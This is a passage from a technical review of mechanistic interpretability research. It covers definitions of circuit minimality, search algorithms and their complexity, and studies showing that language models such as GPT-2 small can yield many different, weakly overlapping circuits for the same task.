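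Both projects support the idea that models can do these tasks with much smaller circuits than ordinary training produces. The extra connections in a dense model may still be in use, because one model may use a connection that an equally capable model does without.

The main objection to explaining dense models through sparse ones is that the sparse model may compute the answer differently. Draye and colleagues, for example, trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty on attention links. Both gave correct sums. The ordinary model spread information about each digit across all positions. The sparse model first attended to the two digits it had to add, and in the next layer attended to the carried digit only when there was one. A description of the sparse model would therefore be a poor account of the ordinary one.

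The objection is probably weaker for sparse post-training, which starts from the dense model's weights and may preserve much of its mechanism. But the training constrains only the model's predictions, and Draye and colleagues describe it as letting the model reorganise its connections. A circuit from the sparse GPT-2 small is therefore a hypothesis about the original, which researchers can test by patching the corresponding heads in the dense model. OpenAI's researchers report preliminary results from a more direct approach. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their internal activations, so that they can carry a change in part of the sparse model over to the dense one.

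## What it means for a circuit to be minimal

Whether a backup path belongs in a circuit depends on what "minimal" means. Researchers use several definitions, and a circuit can meet one but fail another.

Wang and colleagues counted a circuit $C$ as minimal if every component $v$ matters in at least one situation. For each $v$ there has to be a set $K$ of other components in the circuit such that, with $K$ already gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference to performance $F$:

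$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|.$$

The set $K$ can be empty, but it can also contain exactly the components that $v$ backs up. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* illustrates this with a toy model that has two subtasks, each worth half a point. Component A does the first. B1 does the second, and B2 takes over if B1 is missing. Removing B2 from the full circuit changes nothing, but once B1 is gone, removing B2 lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. So {A, B1, B2} is minimal under this criterion, which excludes inert components but allows replaceable ones. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would keep A and only one of the other two.

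The minimality test also allows some components that do nothing useful. In a second toy model, component A does the whole task, two other components always output −1 and +1, and the model adds up all three outputs. Removing only one of the constant pair ruins the result, so all three components pass, although A alone scores just as well. If a researcher draws the pair as a single node, that node fails, because removing it changes nothing. Dividing a graph more finely, for example by moving from heads to edges, can therefore turn a circuit that isn't minimal into one that is.

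### Four definitions and an example

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives four definitions of minimality, ordered from weakest to strongest. Each requires a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the KL divergence is below some limit. The weakest, quasi-minimality, comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025).

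A network with six nodes shows how the definitions differ. It takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Equal nodes cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$. Removing a node sets it to 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

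| Definition | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Why the example fails the next definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six nodes | $v_6$ can go |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any nonempty set of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | $\{v_1\}$ is smaller |
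| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ | – |

The third example works because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, while neither node alone gives $x_2$. The word "nonempty" is necessary in the subset-minimal definition because removing nothing leaves a faithful circuit faithful. Hadad and colleagues use $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five nodes breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.

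Wang and colleagues' criterion has no clear place in this ranking. It rejects the six-node circuit because $v_6$ never makes a difference, but it accepts {A, B1, B2}, which isn't locally minimal.

### Searching for a minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues analyse three algorithms by how often each checks whether a circuit is faithful. The greedy algorithm goes through the components once and deletes each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. ACDC is an example. The exhaustive version repeats the pass until it finds nothing more to delete.

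Binary search, which Adolfi and colleagues introduced for this problem, puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the search tries removing more components. If not, it tries removing fewer. It ends when it finds a $k$ such that removing the first $k$ components leaves the circuit faithful but removing one more breaks it. That next component is the one a quasi-minimal circuit needs.

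| Algorithm | Checks for $n$ components | Checks for 32,491 edges | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About $\log_2 n$ | 15 | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Greedy | $n$ | 32,491 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Exhaustive | Up to $n(n+1)/2$ | Up to 528 million | Returns a locally minimal circuit |

None of the three algorithms is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit. On the XOR network, a greedy search that starts with $v_6$ deletes only that node, and further passes don't remove any of the other five. Binary search in the same order removes $v_6$, $v_5$ and $v_4$ at once and returns $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ after two checks, but if it starts with $v_1$, it returns all six nodes. Binary search has the weakest guarantee of the three, and it finds the smallest circuit here only because the order was lucky.

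These searches fail because adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if this never happens, and they prove that one greedy pass then finds a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass kept component $c$, but the final circuit contains a faithful circuit $C'$ that does not include $c$. When the pass tested removing $c$, the remaining graph still contained all of $C'$. By monotonicity that graph was faithful, so the pass would have deleted $c$.

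Ordinary faithfulness tests on language models are probably not monotonic, because circuits contain components that work against each other, such as the Name Mover and Negative Name Mover Heads. Hadad and colleagues construct a stricter test that is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit's output must stay within a tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, even when the removed components are set to any values they could produce on inputs from a region at least as large. A component that is added back produces only values the test already covered, so it cannot cause a new failure.

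The proof also assumes that a single input could have produced any mixture of activations from different inputs. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, since the activations in one layer determine those in the next.

### A lower bound on circuit size

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be far larger than the smallest faithful circuit. To find out how much larger, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal breaks faithfulness whatever else the circuit contains. Every faithful circuit must therefore include at least one component from each blocking set.

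Suppose the known blocking sets are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{c, d\}$. The smallest set that contains a component from each is $\{a, c\}$, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two components. If $\{a, c\}$ is faithful, it is cardinally minimal. Otherwise the bound still holds, and finding more blocking sets may raise it but cannot lower it.

Monotonicity makes blocking sets easy to recognise, because we can remove a set from the full model and check whether the rest is faithful. Without monotonicity, this test can give a false lower bound on circuit size. For example, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the full XOR network, which would suggest that a faithful circuit needs at least five nodes, but $v_1$ alone is faithful.

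The algorithm tries single components first, then pairs, then triples. A network with 34 components has 6,579 sets of one to three components. GPT-2 small's edges form nearly six trillion triples, so the method would need a much coarser graph for that model.

### Experiments on vision models

Hadad and colleagues ran all their experiments on small vision models, with neurons or image filters as the components. They compared two versions of the greedy algorithm. One checked that the circuit's output stayed close to the model's on a few sample images. The other used verification software to prove that it stayed close under every sufficiently small change to those images. They then tested whether the circuits from the first version were also robust to these changes.

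| Task | Components in the model | Average size, sampled check | Share of those circuits that were robust | Average size, proven robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Objects and animals | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

Some components that looked surplus on the sample images were therefore necessary on nearly identical ones. The number of surplus components also depends on how strict the test is. For the digits, the proven circuits averaged 14.5 of the 34 neurons when each pixel could change by up to 0.005, and 28.8 when it could change by up to 0.05. The proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a third of a second for the sampled checks.

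The minimality experiment used only the digit network, with 50 images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. Binary search was fastest but gave the largest circuits, and the greedy algorithm gave smaller ones. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound, and some greedy circuits matched it, so they were as small as possible if the test was monotonic. These results suggest that a greedy search can do well on a tiny network, but they provide little evidence about transformers. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

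### Statistical tests of published circuits

For language models, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests instead of proofs. Their minimality test starts with the average change in the circuit's task score $s$ when one edge $e$ is missing:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the correct answer, and the absolute value prevents cancellation between prompts.

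To decide which changes are negligible, the researchers add a random path from input to output to the circuit, delete one of the edges that path added, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to see how much removing a presumably irrelevant edge changes the score. They call a circuit edge unnecessary if they can reject the hypothesis that its effect exceeds more than 90% of these changes. Because a circuit has many edges, they divide the significance level of 0.05 by the number of edges they test. With 500 edges, each test would need a p-value of 0.0001 or less.

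A circuit passes if the test doesn't show that any edge is unnecessary. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the strict correction makes unnecessary edges harder to detect.

Shi and colleagues also ran two other strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. In the independence test, the circuit is removed, and the scores of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. They applied all three tests to two circuits in models compiled from known programs and to four circuits that researchers had found by hand. One of those four performs the induction task, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

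| Circuit | Minimality | Equivalence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Docstring | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which is direct evidence that adding edges doesn't always help. The Docstring circuit also had a few removable edges, although it passed the test. Random edges in that small model have almost no effect, so an edge in the circuit could have a very small effect and still stand out from them.

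The IOI result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' criterion. Shi and colleagues tested edges instead of heads and left the rest of the circuit in place, so an edge that serves only as a backup can fail their test. The fifth of the edges that were removable may therefore include both inert and replaceable edges. Two edges that cancel each other would pass, since removing only one of them harms the circuit's performance.

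The circuits found by hand did much better against random circuits. Those for IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Those for Induction and Docstring were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less reliable. With interchange ablation, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that such damage is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

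### How hard the search is

Adolfi and colleagues studied how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They analysed multilayer perceptrons, treating single neurons as components, and considered circuits that reproduce the network's output either on one given input or on all possible inputs.

| Circuit to find | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
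| Subset-minimal, at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Subset-minimal, any size | Open | Open |
| Quasi-minimal, any size | Polynomial time | Open |

Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes superpolynomial time in the worst case, and most computer scientists expect that no algorithm avoids this. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder still. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. If faithfulness were monotonic, the greedy algorithm would settle the open problem of finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size, but faithfulness isn't monotonic in general.

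Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why automatic searches return unnecessary components. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit must have at least one essential component, but may contain many others that could be removed.

The results describe the worst case. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. NP-completeness is also useful in practice, because researchers can translate an NP-complete problem into a standard logical form for which good solvers exist.

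Some questions about backups are feasible to answer when they involve only a few components. Testing whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ components from a group of $h$ takes at most $2^h$ runs per input. For the three Name Mover Heads and their eight documented backups, $h = 11$, so the maximum is 2,048 runs per input.

### Minimality with a threshold

Some recent work builds a numerical threshold into the definition. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula to fit them. They call a circuit faithful if its accuracy is within $\delta$ of the full model's, and minimal if patching any one of its components $c$ leaves a gap of at least $\delta$:

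$$\left|\,T(M) - T(M_{C \downarrow c})\,\right| \ge \delta \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where $T$ is accuracy and $M_{C \downarrow c}$ is the circuit without $c$. This is close to local minimality with a particular faithfulness test.

The gap is measured from the full model, so a component with a small effect can count as necessary. If $\delta$ is 0.10 and the circuit already falls 0.08 short of the full model, a component that contributes only 0.02 is necessary by this definition.

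Their search tests many combinations of components at once instead of deleting components in sequence. It minimises

$$|C| + 100 \sum_i \max(0,\, T_i - S_i(C)),$$

where $S_i(C)$ is the circuit's score on measure $i$ and $T_i$ is the required score. Each component costs one point, and falling short of a required score costs far more. van Breda and Acar report smaller circuits than one-by-one patching gave, and a final pass of single deletions rarely found anything else to remove. But the size still depended on the set-up. Circuits for producing a sine function had between 52 and 69 components, depending on the ablation and the score.

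Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, use a threshold to keep substitutes in the circuit. They look for the smallest set of heads $H$ from which any $K$ heads are enough to restore performance:

$$S\big((M \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \ge S(B) + \epsilon\,\big(S(M) - S(B)\big) \quad \text{for every } H' \subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| = K.$$

Here $S$ measures how well a simple classifier can read the answer from the model's final layer, and $B$ is a baseline model without the heads under study. With $K = 1$, every head in $H$ could replace all the others. For Gemma-9B, Chowdhary and colleagues set $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, so any ten heads had to recover at least a quarter of the lost performance.

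Any set of exactly $K$ heads meets the formula trivially, because putting all of them back restores the whole model. Chowdhary and colleagues say that the rest of the model contributes little without $H$. They list this as a property of the circuit, but the definition must require it in order to pick out important heads.

### Should the smallest circuit win?

The usual argument for small circuits is that they are easier to understand. Subset-minimality also guarantees that disabling any component stops the circuit from reproducing the behaviour. A circuit with surplus edges lacks this guarantee, and a reader may invent roles for edges that have none.

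Disabling a component of a circuit may not affect the full model the way it affects the circuit. In Niels and Iván's first toy model, {A, B1} is one of the smallest faithful circuits. Because it omits B2, a reader relying on it would wrongly predict that removing B1 halves the model's score. An IOI circuit without the Backup Name Mover Heads would lead to the same kind of error.

The XOR network shows the opposite mistake. Its smallest faithful circuit, $\{v_1\}$, leaves out $v_2$, which wrongly suggests that $v_2$ is irrelevant. Removing $v_2$ from the full network changes the output from $x_2$ to $x_1 \oplus x_2$.

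Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion detects the missing backup but not the missing $v_2$, because it tests only the removal of components already in the circuit. So $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, complete and as small as possible, but it still misrepresents what the intact network depends on.

The smallest circuit is a good description of what is enough to perform a task. To predict what happens when part of the model changes, a researcher may need a larger circuit that includes backups and components that cancel each other. If two circuits predict the model's response to the same interventions equally well, it makes sense to prefer the smaller one. But circuits such as {A, B1} and {A, B2} can be equally small and equally faithful, so size may not be enough to decide between them.

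## Why one task can yield many different circuits

Trained networks can also contain several equally good circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute Boolean functions such as XOR and checked every possible circuit. Many computed the function without error. Even for a single circuit, they found several incompatible ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They call this non-identifiability, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters the data cannot determine uniquely.

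The XOR network, with only two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough to search completely, but language models are far too large for that. Three studies from 2026 approach the question indirectly, by searching for circuits that differ as much as possible, by changing the words in the prompts, and by changing the analyst's settings.

### Searching for circuits with little overlap

The two IOI circuits with an IoU of 4.1% came from a search that Chen and colleagues designed to avoid edges it had already used. It builds on DiscoGP, a method that learns a mask over all edges, much as Edge Pruning does. Each edge $e$ has a learned number $l_e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 if the search is likely to keep the edge. After finding one circuit $R$, they search again and minimise

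$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \frac{\lambda_s}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e) + \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

The fidelity term favours circuits that give correct answers on their own, and the completeness term favours circuits whose removal makes the model fail. The last two terms penalise every edge by up to $\lambda_s/|E|$, plus up to $\lambda_o/|E|$ more if the edge is already in $R$. The search can still reuse an edge if the benefit outweighs the extra penalty.

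The search uses zero ablation and scores circuits by accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct name is more likely than the wrong one. The two circuits both scored 100%, and removing either one lowered the model's accuracy to about 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The penalty accounts for much of the difference between the circuits, but not all of it. Two searches that differed only in their random seeds found circuits that shared 292 edges, an IoU of 18.5%. On grammar tasks and the Docstring task, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% with the penalty and by 19.7% to 26.4% without it.

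Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches on IOI with the penalty. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of the same sizes would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges. The circuits found by the searches therefore overlap far more than they would by chance.

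The circuits differ more in their connections than in their components. The two main IOI circuits use 68% and 73% of the model's components, and the IoU of these two sets is 64%, not much above the 54% that random selection would give.

Whether the model uses both circuits is less clear. Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active in normal operation, unlike backups that respond to damage. But removing the first circuit makes the model fail, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. If the second circuit were independent, it should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the other edges left in the model interfere with the second one.

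Other search methods also return different circuits from run to run, and the amount of variation depends on the objective. When the objective was to match the model's full distribution over next tokens, Edge Pruning's IOI circuits averaged 499 edges, with 226 common to all runs. When the objective was only to favour the correct name, they averaged 320 edges, with 35 common to all runs. Many circuits can pick the right name, but fewer can also reproduce the rest of the model's predictions.

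### A circuit of three edges

The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits reach over 90% accuracy on their own. Chen and colleagues searched these edges for the smallest circuit that still worked and found a chain of three that scored 86.7%. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is a surprising part of the three-edge circuit because Wang and colleagues classed it as a Negative Name Mover Head, which normally lowers the logit of the correct name. The head may now work by counting names. The circuit has no query or key edges, so the head's attention weights cannot depend on the prompt, and it has to average evenly over all the tokens so far. If it suppresses each name it attends to, it suppresses "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. That would give the right answer on most IOI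 prompts without the steps in the manual circuit. The three-edge circuit may therefore be a shortcut that works in the stripped-down network but is weak evidence of how the full model does the task.

Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, well below 50%, so the damaged model usually ranks the wrong name above the right one. This drop is hard to explain because the edges form one chain, so a second cut should add little to the effect of the first.

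As a set, the three edges do seem to matter for the mixed task. Without them, DiscoGP could not find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It could find good circuits once Chen and colleagues separated the prompts by name order. But within each group the correct name is always in the same place, either first or second, so a circuit no longer has to detect which name appears twice. It can succeed by copying the name from that place.

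### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect different circuits with the same behaviour. Suppose each edge changes the logits by a fixed amount, whichever other edges are present. With $m$ logits on each of $N$ prompts, the effect of an edge is a list of $D = Nm$ numbers, and the effect of a circuit is the sum of its edges' lists.

If no number in an edge's list is larger than $B$ in absolute value, each number in the sum for a circuit of $s$ edges lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Rounding these sums to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ leaves at most

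$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

different results. The number of circuits with $s$ edges is $\binom{E}{s}$, where $E$ is the number of edges in the model. If this is greater than $K$, at least two circuits must round to the same result, so their effects on every logit differ by at most $\delta$. If it is greater by a large enough factor, some of the matching circuits must also have few edges in common. Finally, if the model prefers its answer by a margin of at least $\gamma$, any circuit whose logits are all within $\gamma/2$ of the model's gives the same answer.

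The guarantee is weak for a model like GPT-2 small. The proof counts one edge for the output of each head or MLP, which makes 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. The guarantee can therefore cover at most 23 numbers, such as one logit difference on each of 23 prompts, if each number can take 100 distinguishable values.

A bigger problem is that two circuits can match each other without matching the model. The theorem assumes that the circuits stay close to the model, but the counting argument doesn't show that they do. The counting argument makes it plausible that different circuits have similar effects, but the experiments are better evidence that some of those circuits can do the task.

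Yavuz (2026) tested a smaller version of the question in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with Simba as the intermediate answer and Scar as the final one. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of those neurons.

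In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Still, the pattern makes sense, because there are more ways to change an answer when the margin is small and, by the same logic, more ways to preserve it when the margin is large.

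### Changing the words but not the task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and the model should then produce the target. The meaning of the words is irrelevant, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

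One study used four sets of 703 words, matched for length and ranging from fairly rare to very common in the training data. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all four sets. The study ran ACDC on three separate samples from each condition for each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different frequency bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band. The average IoU was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within them in the largest model, and 0.763 and 0.795 in the smallest. The differences between bands are statistically reliable, but a researcher with only one circuit per band could easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for a separate mechanism for rare words.

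When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on the other bands, accuracy was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower on average. But in the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means the smaller circuits cannot fully replace the larger ones.

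They then looked at the edges that varied. For each band $b$, they started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added edges specific to that band, and measured the gain in accuracy $\Delta$ on every band. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the edges' own band:

$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_{b \to b'} \text{ over } b' \ne b}{\Delta_b}.$$

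The added edges' gain on the other bands ranged from 81% of the gain on their own band in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, where they gained 73.3 points on the other bands and 75.6 on their own. The same number of random edges gained only 1 to 3 points.

These figures may be less striking than they look. The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, but in every model the gain from adding them equals, to two decimal places, the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The added set may therefore also have included edges found in two, three or four conditions, which would be expected to help on several bands.

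#### The core that repeated searches share

The overlap between the circuits depends on how strictly one defines their shared core. The edges found in all five conditions recover 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges found in at least three conditions close at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. A strict intersection loses an edge whenever a single search returns a substitute, so it can become very small even when most searches find the same edges. The 11 edges common to the 20 IOI circuits are therefore a poor measure of how much those circuits share.

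Searches on different samples from the same band also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet each circuit did about as well on test prompts from another sample as on those from its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find.

Another test used the full model instead of circuits, patching the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not both prompts came from the same word-frequency band. Patching worked best late in the model, where the stream may already contain the answer. So the models encode their answers in the same form for rare and common words, but they could still compute those answers in different ways.

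#### A case with two real mechanisms

The methods Bayat Makou and colleagues used might have found circuits interchangeable even if their mechanisms were different. To check this, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorised table. In six of the models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads in the later layers, while using the table relied on MLPs.

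The same analysis separated the two rules. The average IoU was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Circuit size alone would give 0.141. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other (transfer efficiency was −6%). The analysis can therefore detect a sharp division between mechanisms, though a partial division in a large pretrained model would be harder to find.

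Results were similar to those for copying on a second task, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Across another 75 circuits, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% on the three bands with matched word lengths, and the edges found in at least three conditions recovered almost all the accuracy. Only Pythia-410M did significantly better on the band its circuit came from, by 1.9 points. Unlike in copying, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models.

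### How the test changes the score

Bayat Makou and colleagues used edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, a circuit with one edge from head 9.9 would get all 76 of that head's outgoing edges.

On the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model was about 12% with edge-level evaluation and 97% with source-level evaluation, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. These sets of edges are incomplete by design, and a full circuit that already works well has less room to improve. But source-level evaluation gives the same score to any two circuits with the same sending components, even if their edges differ, so it cannot show whether the choice of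 edges matters.

The type of ablation can change the score just as much. Miller and colleagues identified six choices behind a faithfulness score in 2024:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

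In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two made all six methodological choices the same way. Two reasonable tests of whether a circuit is sufficient can differ. Patching corrupted values into everything outside the circuit forces the clean information to travel through the circuit, whereas patching clean values into the circuit during a corrupted run also lets that information flow along edges outside it.

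In Chen and colleagues' experiments with ACDC, the replacement values greatly affected both the size of the circuits and their consistency across runs. They kept the threshold fixed and varied only the order in which ACDC tested heads in the same layer. With interchange ablation, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run.

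Yavuz found a similar contrast with individual neurons. Setting 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero lowered the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values barely change from one question to the next. The model's margin depends on the signal from these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

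These differences also complicate Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. With interchange ablation, the added edges helped slightly more on their own band than on others. This advantage was not significant with zero or mean ablation, and the researchers suggest that it came from the interchange method. But with zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models hardly worked, so there was little advantage to detect. With mean ablation, transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%. The non-significant results are therefore not strong evidence that the advantage was absent.

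### Changing the analyst's settings

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Circuits could be useful for this only if two competent analysts would reach compatible conclusions. Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (IOI) fixed and varied the choices an analyst has to make.

The study combined six search objectives, seven types of ablation, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Five of the ablations also needed one of four types of corrupted prompt, which gave

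$$6 \times (5 \times 4 + 2) \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 15{,}840$$

specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it mainly used and how many components took part. Early layers dominated in 47.9% of the circuits and late layers in 43.6%. The full claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits.

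Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, with 2,492 circuits at the smallest size and 2,067 at the largest. A circuit of 10 edges cannot have an IoU above 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Given the sizes Mahale reports, the median IoU would be only 5% even if every circuit contained all the smaller ones. The median of 4% is therefore almost no evidence that circuits of equal size have different edges.

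Even among circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about which layers dominated, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. This is better evidence that an analyst's settings can change the conclusion than the overall figure is.

No single setting was responsible for the disagreement about claims. Using the same evaluation metric reduced it most, but 59.4% of pairs still gave different claims. The metric had little effect on circuit size, which depended mainly on the combination of ablation and corrupted prompt. Standardising only the choices that affect size would therefore leave much of the disagreement about claims.

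### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits do the same computation despite having different edges. Mahale argues that the circuits from different settings are not interchangeable. For each pair, Mahale checked how often both circuits were right or both were wrong on individual prompts. They agreed 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for chance:

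$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from independent answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The result was 0.015.

Many of these circuits did the task too poorly for this to be a fair test, since there is no reason to expect two circuits that cannot do the task to make the same mistakes. The smallest were right on about 51% of prompts, hardly better than guessing. More than half of all the circuits met a threshold for comprehensiveness, but that metric measures how much removing a circuit harms the model, not how well the circuit works alone.

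Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at circuit sizes where accuracy reached about 95%, so poor circuits cannot fully explain the low agreement. But Mahale does not say whether both circuits in each pair answered the same prompts. The random seed determines which prompts are sampled, and if the two circuits answered different prompts, kappa would be near zero for almost any pair.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' results for individual prompts don't settle the question either. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts about whether the answer was right. However, the circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%. Two independent circuits with accuracy $a$ would agree with probability

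$$a^2 + (1-a)^2,$$

which is 79% at the lower accuracy and 92% at the higher one. The observed agreement may therefore also be close to chance. Circuits from different bands agreed at least as often as circuits from the same band, which suggests that word frequency makes little difference, but not that the circuits make the same errors.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Circuits can have equal accuracy and still fail on different prompts. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that circuits often fail to reproduce the model's own errors.

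| Study | What varies | Measure of function | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Edges that the search has to avoid | Accuracy with removed edges set to zero | Very different circuits can pass the same test |
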